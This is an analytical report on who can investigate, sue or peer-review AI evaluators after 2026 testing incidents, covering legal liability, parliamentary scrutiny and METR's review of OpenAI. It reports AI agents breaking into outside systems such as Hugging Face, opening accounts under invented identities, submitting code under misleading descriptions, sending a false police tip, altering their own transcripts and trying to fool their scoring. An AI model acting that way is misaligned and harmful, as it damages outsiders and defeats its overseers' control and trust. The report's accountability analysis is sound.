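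A first notice can avoid most errors by leaving out motives and causes. It needs to state what the agent reached, when, whether it has stopped and which other organisations might be exposed. Arnold and Llerena think deadlines could be relaxed for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. That may be reasonable for the report to a government, but not for warnings to victims or to others using the same test environment. Even a two-day delay, like Irregular's in telling OpenAI, can leave a known fault in place for another customer.

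Candid reports are harder to get than fast ones. Hoefer warns that a report describing what engineers knew and which safeguards failed could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another tester. By December, the Trump administration had issued a memo giving agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Easing liability might persuade a company to report what it already knows.

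Neither incentives nor deadlines help much when nobody has noticed the incident. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule could therefore have shortened the delay of more than two months by only a few days. To shorten it further, a law would have to require organisations to monitor their tests and read the logs promptly.

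## Who can investigate an evaluator and hold it liable?

Several public bodies can question a government institute about a test that went wrong, but few have the technical skill to examine the test themselves. Private evaluators face less public scrutiny and answer mainly to the developers that hire them. A victim could sue either kind of evaluator, but most claims would face serious obstacles, and no court has yet decided a case about a testing incident.

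### AISI's legal status

AISI is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament established it or defines its duties. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

Ministers have considered putting AISI on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports of a planned bill that would have made AISI an arm's-length body, which operates at some distance from ministers. But when a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Although these discussions were about giving AISI power over developers, the lack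 of a statute also means that no law limits AISI's own tests or names anyone to inspect them.

On 22 July 2026, the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's agents first acted against outsiders three days later.

### Who has the power, and who has the skill?

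The table lists the main bodies that could examine a government institute. The first five are British and the last three American.

| Body | What it can demand | Ability to examine a test |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | AISI's records; they can also stop its tests | Depends on AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Commons select committees | Witnesses and papers | Little without outside advisers |
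| National Audit Office | Documents and explanations | Strong on management and spending, weaker on AI |
| Information Commissioner | Information about the use of personal data | Some technical staff, but a narrow remit |
| Police | Evidence of a crime, with a warrant if necessary | Specialist cybercrime units |
| Commerce Department's inspector general | The department's records, and outsiders' documents by subpoena | Experience of auditing computer security |
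| Government Accountability Office | Federal agencies' records | A science and technology team |
| Congress | Witnesses and records, by subpoena | Mostly relies on staff and the Government Accountability Office |

### Ministers

Ministers have the most direct power over AISI, since they can change its instructions or appoint an outsider to investigate it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that AISI had investigated its own incident and published the results, but he did not announce a separate inquiry (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He also said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would have "almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents, a more direct statement than any in AISI's own account.

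The government responded differently to a later cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham, the prime minister, ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The cases are not equivalent, because the department was the victim of an attack, not its source, but ministers clearly don't need a new law to order an investigation.

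They do need expertise, and AISI has much of the government's. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), and is helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. If AISI caused the next incident, ministers could end up relying on its advice about what went wrong. The National Cyber Security Centre is the obvious alternative. AISI briefed it and other authorities on the day it discovered the July incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. But the centre also supported AISI's work on its new test environment, so it would be a less independent judge of a failure there.

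### Parliament's questions

On 4 September, a month after AISI disclosed its incident, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked Narayan about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face but not about AISI's own incident. It asked what the attack implied for Britain's safety framework, which reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate, what the government had discussed with developers, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

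The rest of the letter was about the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, who was taking a job at Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered that part on 18 September and wrote that Narayan would respond separately on AI safety. Narayan does not appear to have published that response. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

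The business committee had trouble even arranging a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when members would be away. De Zoete eventually appeared on 13 October alongside the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant, according to the committee's hearing notice, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

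A select committee can call for witnesses and papers, but civil servants like de Zoete give evidence on behalf of ministers. AISI's move has also complicated scrutiny, because Commons committees generally scrutinise particular departments, and the business committee's formal remit covers the business department, not the Cabinet Office. The committee's November report listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including inadequate liability and redress, but not the oversight of AISI. The committee could still examine that oversight in the long-term inquiry it has opened.

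### Auditors, regulators and the police

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, has a legal right to see departments' documents. It is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, but it could ask who approved open internet access for AISI's tests, and why nobody reviewed that decision as models improved. Ordinary auditors could answer those questions, but they would need AI specialists to judge whether a test had been badly designed.

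The Information Commissioner can investigate the use of personal data, and a 2025 law transfers this role to a new Information Commission. Mythos 5 collected information about a project's maintainers, and collecting information about identifiable people normally counts as processing personal data. The regulator could therefore ask what lawful basis AISI had, even if AISI's agents stole nothing. It would have no reason to examine parts of the test that did not involve personal data.

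Anyone can also request records from AISI under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government normally has to answer within 20 working days. It can withhold material for reasons including national security, commercial interests and confidentiality, all of which could apply to a test of an unreleased model. The Act does not cover METR or Irregular, although it could cover letters they sent to AISI.

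The police have stronger powers to gather evidence, but they need grounds to suspect a crime, and a badly run test is not a crime in itself.

### Who can examine CAISI?

The Commerce Department's inspector general can open an investigation into CAISI without a complaint. Inspectors general can see their department's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, which could include a developer or contractor involved in a test. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, usually investigates when a congressional committee requests it or a law requires it. It could compare CAISI's rules with what its staff did.

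The public has weaker access. People can request CAISI's records under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and requesters sometimes have to sue. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court for a copy of the White House's voluntary framework for AI security.

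Congress has focused on developers. LaCasse reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. Two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, also asked for information, but OpenAI's reply did not include the incident logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

House Democrats, who regained the chamber in November, had been planning to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won. Such a committee could subpoena records from CAISI and private evaluators as well as developers, and a subpoena is harder to refuse than a letter. The committee would need technical staff to interpret thousands of pages of an agent's activity.

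### Private evaluators and the problem of intent

No public body routinely inspects the tests that METR or Irregular run. California has passed a law to register AI auditors, but LaCasse reports that the state has until 2029 to set up the registry. Until then, outside scrutiny of a private evaluator will come mostly from its customers or, after an incident, from police, regulators and courts.

Hacking laws are difficult to apply to an AI agent because the agent is not a legal person. A prosecutor would have to prove what a human at the evaluator or developer knew and intended. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function in order to get access they know is unauthorised. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access without authorisation.

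People who run hacking tests intend their agents to break into computers, but only those set up for the exercise. It would be very hard to prove that AISI's staff meant Mythos 5 to target a stranger. In the tests with Irregular, the prompt stated that the network was offline, which is evidence that nobody intended an attack on an outside company.

The law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) noted that there was no evidence of malicious intent in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but a well-meaning researcher who knowingly enters a stranger's computer can still break the law. Testers' best defence is that they did not know, which becomes less convincing after each warning. OpenAI's staff had traced unauthorised scanning to the same evaluation two weeks before the attack began.

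Carelessness would still not be enough for most of these offences. Britain has a separate offence that covers recklessness about damage to a computer, but the defendant must know that the act itself is unauthorised. A prosecutor might have a case if an evaluator repeated a test knowing that its agents were likely to enter outsiders' systems. No court has decided how much warning an evaluator must have had to be convicted.

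When Järviniemi and colleagues asked, Mythos 5 often answered that its attack would harm a real person. But on ordinary legal principles, a court would not treat a model's statement as the knowledge of staff who had never read it, though this too is untested.

### Negligence, contracts and platform rules

A victim can claim negligence without proving intent. They have to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a type of damage that the law compensates.

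In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), Britain's Supreme Court held the police liable to a passer-by who was hurt when officers knocked her over during an arrest. By analogy, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could owe a duty to people whom its tests put in danger. AISI has admitted that it was slow to reconsider internet access, which would help a claimant show carelessness. Narayan's remark about preventable incidents would be harder to use, because parliamentary privilege restricts how courts can use statements made in Parliament.

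Proving damage is a greater obstacle, because English negligence law generally gives no compensation for financial loss alone, or for distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code lost time but probably has no worthwhile negligence claim. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted has a stronger claim, although the law is unsettled on when loss of data counts as damage to property.

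Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. An evaluator could count as having used the system. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, and Irregular and Anthropic could each argue that the other was at fault.

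The contract between the two companies might settle which one has to pay, but the hacked companies were not parties to it and probably couldn't enforce it. They could sue both parties to the contract and leave the court to divide the blame. American hacking law allows some victims to sue, usually only if they lost at least $5,000, but it requires intent for most claims and excludes claims about negligently designed software.

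Platforms have a quicker remedy. Terms of service like GitHub's, which AISI's agents broke, let a platform delete material and close accounts. GitHub's ability to sue for breach of contract is less clear, because an agent had opened accounts in the names of invented people. American laws on electronic contracts allow software to bind the person using it even if no human has read the terms. That suggests the tester would be bound, but legislators wrote those laws long before software could invent a person and open an account in that person's name.

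### Does a government institute have immunity?

AISI has no general immunity from civil claims. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the British government for most wrongs committed by its staff. AISI is not a separate legal person, so the defendant would probably be the Cabinet Office. A claimant unsure which department to sue, perhaps because of a reorganisation, can sue the Attorney General instead.

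Criminal law gives the government more protection. A statute normally binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by clear implication, and the Computer Misuse Act does neither, so a prosecution of the department itself would probably fail. Individual officials are not exempt from the Act merely because they work for the state, but a prosecutor would have to prove what they knew.

The US government is immune unless it has agreed to be sued. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal employees, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. CAISI could argue that switching off a safeguard to make a test realistic was such a decision. That argument would fail if CAISI's staff had broken a mandatory rule, as the Supreme Court explained in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Written rules for dangerous tests would therefore make CAISI easier to sue when staff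 ignored them.

Suing a foreign government is even harder. A man in Maryland sued Ethiopia, alleging that it had infected his computer with spyware. An American appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. Someone in the United States harmed by an AISI test would probably have to sue in Britain.

### California's case against OpenAI

The closest pending case concerns a developer that tested its own models. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights a community shares. The state wants a court order to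 stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI has a fair point about how widespread the problem is, but this doesn't answer the allegation that it ignored warnings about its own tests.

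Much of the case would not apply to an evaluator. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its practices while building and testing dangerous models. AISI and METR do not sell AI models, and California courts have held that the Unfair Competition Law does not apply to public bodies. Irregular is a business that makes claims about its expertise, so a similar action against it is easier to imagine. If the court agreed that poor containment made an attack foreseeable, victims of other tests would cite the decision, though a trial court's ruling would not bind other courts.

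The suit has already made public information that letters from politicians had not. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The complaint, as Xinhua reports it, alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in its tests more than 80 times, by its own count to the state's investigators, and had told the public about only 27 of those cases. The court has not tested those figures.

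### What can a person targeted by a test do?

Someone who receives a suspicious message or code change should save it, note the times and account names, and avoid running anything it contains. The platform can close the accounts and preserve its own records. If the agent got into a computer or stole a password, the victim should change passwords and report the intrusion to the police without waiting to learn who was responsible.

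Once victims know who the tester is, they can ask it in writing what the agent reached, copied or changed, and whether the tester has deleted its copies. British data-protection law also gives people whom AISI's agents researched or contacted the right to request the personal data AISI holds about them. They do not have to live in Britain, the request is normally free, and AISI usually has a month to answer. AISI could withhold some records, for instance to protect national security.

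If the answer is inadequate, the person can complain to the data-protection regulator or go to court. Compensation under data-protection law can cover distress, so a data-protection claim may suit the maintainer in AISI's test better than a negligence claim. But no court has decided whether a tester is responsible for personal data that its agent collected outside the task. People in Britain can also ask their MP to refer a complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by government departments and can recommend compensation.

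A lawsuit makes most sense for an organisation that can prove substantial losses, such as the cost of restoring a database. The organisation should ask the evaluator and the developer early on to preserve their logs. A victim with a claim against CAISI generally has only two years to file it with the agency before going to court.

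## Can evaluators review one another?

Evaluators began reviewing one another in 2026, but the reviews they have published so far mostly examine how AI models behaved rather than how the testers did. METR and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in August. METR also agreed to review AISI's incident and Anthropic's, but neither review appears to have come out by early December.

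Peer review here means that one evaluator examines another's conduct and methods. It goes further than peer review at a scientific journal, where referees usually read a finished paper without visiting the laboratory.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In the fullest example so far, outside researchers investigated a developer's test of its own models, which is much the same work as reviewing another evaluator's test. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and it agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August.

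In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) list the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

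The answer to the seventh question partly suited OpenAI, because it moved some of the blame from the model to the evaluation, ExploitGym. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended route, and an impossible task pushes agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was still a good one to ask, and AISI found a similar fault in its own test.

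The agreement left out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to a shared software server on 26 June and that the last serious attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. These are sensible reasons, but the dates excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

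The most important exclusion was OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators had no mandate to assess its safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned remedies. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unauthorised scanning to the same evaluation and let it continue. That decision fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered it.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, which the investigators used to analyse the records. METR estimated that this usage was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except the general scope and terms of the work.

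### Six days with the records

OpenAI and METR originally planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simpler, broader search. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

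A reviewer who relies on the reviewed organisation for records needs a way to tell whether anything is missing. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see only a little over 90% of the agents' activity. Any future reviewer could repeat this check with little effort.

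The investigators could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. Agents had altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although every alteration the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

The volume of material caused a more serious problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so nobody could read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another.

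GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement was also too lenient. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model check the summary. It suggested that the first copy had, if anything, been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the plan. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the model had lied to them, but they doubt that they would have noticed one.

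The investigators could not have covered so much material in six days without AI. A model from another developer could have checked a sample, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product read its confidential records. Human reviewers can avoid this problem in smaller incidents, such as AISI's, which involved 122 runs.

### How independent was it?

The first argument against calling this investigation independent is that OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could cut the text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on the main model's training. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report in advance or check its claims. Because the two reports came out on the same day, a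 reader could easily assume that one confirmed the other.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another source of pressure in METR's dependence on good relations with developers. They worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers cannot know what the report would have said if METR had not needed OpenAI's cooperation again.

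The investigators say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, but it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had complained about. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scoring, which contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive. Most of the objections above are possible only because the investigators also published the terms of the work.

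The analysis was independent, but the scope and the published text were not. This arrangement is acceptable for establishing what the agents did, especially since Hugging Face had already published its own evidence. It would be a poor way to find out whether managers had ignored a warning, because the organisation with the most to lose from the answer could exclude that question from the review.

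METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about the attack a month later (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Congress therefore had a source on the incident besides OpenAI, though one with no mandate to judge OpenAI's decisions.

### What became of the AISI and Anthropic reviews?

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its incident on 4 August, it said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. It gave no scope, terms or date. METR later agreed, and AISI started sharing transcripts.

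Anthropic announced a similar plan on 31 August, alongside its own analysis of the AISI test and the incidents with Irregular. It had signed an agreement by 9 September, so METR may be examining the AISI incident for both the organisation that ran the test and the developer of the model.

The list of publications in METR's *Updates* on 23 November did not include either review, and METR's home page did not feature either on 5 December. This does not prove that the reviews are unpublished, because the list leaves out some of METR's work, including the OpenAI investigation. But that investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, whereas by early December four months had passed since AISI's announcement and almost three since Anthropic signed.

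Neither organisation waited for METR before resuming testing. Anthropic had restarted outside cyber evaluations by the end of August, and AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its own. Both may have been right that their new controls were good enough. But an outside opinion would be most useful when deciding whether to restart, and a review that arrives after testing has resumed can't influence that decision.

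Anthropic's review was useful even before METR published anything, because Anthropic found its fourth incident, which its July search had missed, while assembling transcripts to send to METR. Having to hand over a complete set of records made Anthropic look at them again. This is the best evidence from 2026 that peer review can expose incidents that self-examination misses.

The terms of METR's incident review for Anthropic may resemble those of its other recent work for the company, which have varied considerably. The table includes the OpenAI investigation for comparison.

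| METR's work | What METR could see | Developer's power over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents (published in August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | Could redact non-public information | Some excerpts and details of training |
| Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
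| The speed-up of research at Anthropic (November) | Extensive non-public evidence | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's team inside Anthropic (since October) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | No veto; redaction in narrow categories | Not yet clear |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use that power, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. But a veto can affect what a reviewer writes even if nobody uses it.

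According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over publication by the METR team it admitted in October. METR is to publish its own assessments of Anthropic's incidents, risks and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

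This is an improvement, but developers can still withhold a lot, as the next publication showed. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is broader than the categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust that the evidence supports those conclusions.

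METR publishes criticism of the companies it works with. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR was judging a written argument there, but reviewers of a testing incident have to judge what people did, which is more likely to embarrass named individuals.

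### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes already test models together, which can look like peer review. In November 2024, the European Commission and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, members tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. In 2025 they tested agents, with one set of tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another on hacking.

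The British and American institutes had also worked together. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the biological, hacking and software-development abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strength of its safeguards. (US AISI was later renamed CAISI.) Each institute ran its own tests, and the two published a joint technical report.

These exercises help show whether a result depends on the model or on the tester. The same model may score higher at an institute that gives the agent more attempts, better tools or a clearer prompt. Comparing set-ups helps members find such differences and agree on common methods. The network's name since late 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reflects that purpose.

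Joint testing does not examine an evaluator's conduct, because each institute tests on its own systems and then shares its settings and scores. Its partners have no reason to inspect its network controls, read its risk approvals or ask who monitors the runs at weekends. Two institutes that both leave internet access open during tests could agree on a score while exposing outsiders to the same danger. A comparison might reveal an agent's misconduct by chance, if one institute's score looked suspiciously high and its partners asked to read the transcripts.

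An inspection of conduct would also be harder to arrange. Institutes hold confidential information from developers and, in some cases, government secrets, which they may be unable to show a foreign counterpart. The network cannot make a member open its records.

### Accountants, nuclear operators and accreditors

Other professions have used peer review for decades, and the best-known failure was in American accounting. From the late 1970s, firms that audited listed companies had another firm review their work every three years. The firm under review usually chose and paid the reviewer, which looked at the firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. A separate committee looked at lawsuits over particular audits but did not decide whether those audits had failed.

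In early January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced the result of its latest outside review, in which Deloitte & Touche had concluded that Andersen's controls gave reasonable assurance that it met professional standards. About a week later, Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. There had been an earlier warning in June 2001, when American regulators fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of another company, Waste Management.

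Deloitte may have followed the rules of the review. Its job was to check a system of controls, and a firm can have good manuals while one office gives in to an important client. But none of the largest firms had failed such a review in about 25 years, which suggests that the reviews were too lenient as well as too narrow. Each big firm knew that it would soon need a favourable review of its own. Congress responded in 2002 by having a new public board inspect these firms instead.

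Peer review worked better among American nuclear operators. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, knowing that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The institute inspects each site about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It shares its grades with the heads of the other operators but not with the public, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

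Even this system depended on a regulator. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left the following year.

Nuclear operators also shared blind spots. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which runs similar reviews in other countries, focused on how staff operated a plant. It extended its reviews to plant design and preparation for severe accidents only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

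Evaluators may overlook risks in practices they share, which is a serious problem for peer review in AI testing. The AI Security Institute said that the settings behind its July incident, open internet access and disabled filters, had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". A peer that used the same settings in its own tests might well have approved the institute's plans in June.

European accreditors have the most formal system of peer review. Accreditation bodies check the laboratories and certifiers that check products. EU law gives each member state a single accreditation body, which its counterparts from other countries must evaluate. These reviewers also watch its assessors at work, and the accreditors' joint association must publish the outcome. If an accreditor passes, authorities across the EU must accept certificates from the laboratories it approves, which makes passing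 very valuable. The law also bars accreditors from competing with one another, so reviewers can't win or lose customers through their verdicts.

| Peer review | Who chooses the reviewer | Who sees the findings | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting firms before 2002 | Usually the firm under review | The public | Little in practice for a large firm |
| US nuclear operators | The industry's institute | Other operators and the regulator, but not the public | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, closer attention from the regulator |
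| EU accreditors | The accreditors' association | The public sees the outcome | Loss of automatic recognition |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | The public, after redaction | None set in advance |

### What would make peer review work for AI testing?

Publication alone is not enough to make reviews effective. The accounting firms' reports were public and almost always favourable, while the nuclear institute's reports are secret and have helped to end careers, because bad grades reach people who can act on them. Reviews of AI evaluators have no such effect at present. Even if METR found that AISI's monitoring was still inadequate, AISI could continue testing.

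Developers could require peer review without a new law. Anthropic, which already asks outside evaluators to commit to its safety practices, could also ask for a recent peer review and refuse access to an evaluator that had failed one. But this would give developers more power over the organisations that are supposed to check them, and a developer might use a bad review as an excuse to shut out an evaluator whose results it disliked. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the reviewer and set the standard.

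Publication still matters more for AI testing than for nuclear power, because no regulator inspects AI evaluators or reads the private reviews. A published review should at least state its scope, who chose that scope, what the reviewer asked for and did not get, and whether redactions affected the conclusions. METR already provides most of this. The full findings can stay private if publishing them would expose a victim or a working method of attack.

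Rotation is harder to arrange. If different reviewers examine the same organisation over time, each knows that a successor may discover what it missed, and none comes to depend on one relationship. The nuclear institute can draw its teams from dozens of sites, but the accounting profession had only five large firms by 2001, and even fewer organisations can investigate an AI agent's behaviour in depth.

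METR is involved in nearly all of this work. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with AISI, which helps fund it, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee returned to OpenAI, where they had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in its monitoring of agents. If METR misunderstands something about how agents behave, the same mistake could appear in several reviews that look independent.

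The field is growing. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, partly to investigate incidents. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

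Nobody has publicly reviewed METR's tests the way METR is supposed to review AISI's. METR (2026) promised in August to say more about its scan of its past evaluations, but its list of updates showed nothing further by 23 November. AISI has the skills to review METR's tests, but if each reviewed the other, both would have the same reason to be lenient that the accounting firms had.

The shortage of reviewers is less severe for questions about an evaluator's conduct. Very few people can judge whether Mythos 5 believed a maintainer was real, but many more can establish who approved an open internet connection, whether anyone tested the network before the run, and who was monitoring the run on a Saturday. When attackers stole METR's access key, METR had an ordinary security consultancy check its findings. Similar firms could examine how an evaluator runs its tests, leaving the few specialists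 to study the models.

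## What conflicts of interest do AI evaluators have?

Private evaluators depend on developers for models, free computing or fees, and government institutes work for ministers who also want AI companies to invest. These interests could bias what an evaluator finds, what it publishes about a developer, or whether it admits its own mistakes. In most cases, there is public evidence of the interest but not of a biased result. METR is a partial exception because it has acknowledged that its relationships with developers affected some of its decisions about what to publish.

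None of the outside evaluators discussed here is free of conflicts of interest, though they have fewer than a developer testing its own product. AISI, by contrast, has argued that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and have no conflicts of interest.

### Payment by the developer

Irregular sells its tests to developers and wants repeat business, so it might soften a finding that would delay a customer's release. Sequoia Capital, which co-led an $80 million investment in Irregular announced in September 2025, has also invested in OpenAI, so it may have a stake in the test results. There is no public evidence that Irregular has changed a result to please a customer or an investor.

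An evaluator probably faces stronger pressure to play down its own mistakes, since admitting them could lose it contracts or help a victim sue. That may be why Irregular traced the incidents to a single scenario in its August post, although the firm may simply have believed that explanation.

Some evaluators accept payment from developers and try to limit its effects. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that the company generally charges a market rate, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a developer cannot work on that developer's evaluation. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses in every public report whether it received funding. Under these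 rules, evaluators still have an incentive to please developers so that they can test the next model. Accountants who audit companies have the same problem.

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has linked this policy to METR's job of independently judging developers' arguments that their models are safe. METR therefore has to use donations to pay salaries that compete with developers'. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such work unpredictable and insufficient. This is less true of METR, which has recently attracted large pledges, than of evaluators unknown to donors.

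### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

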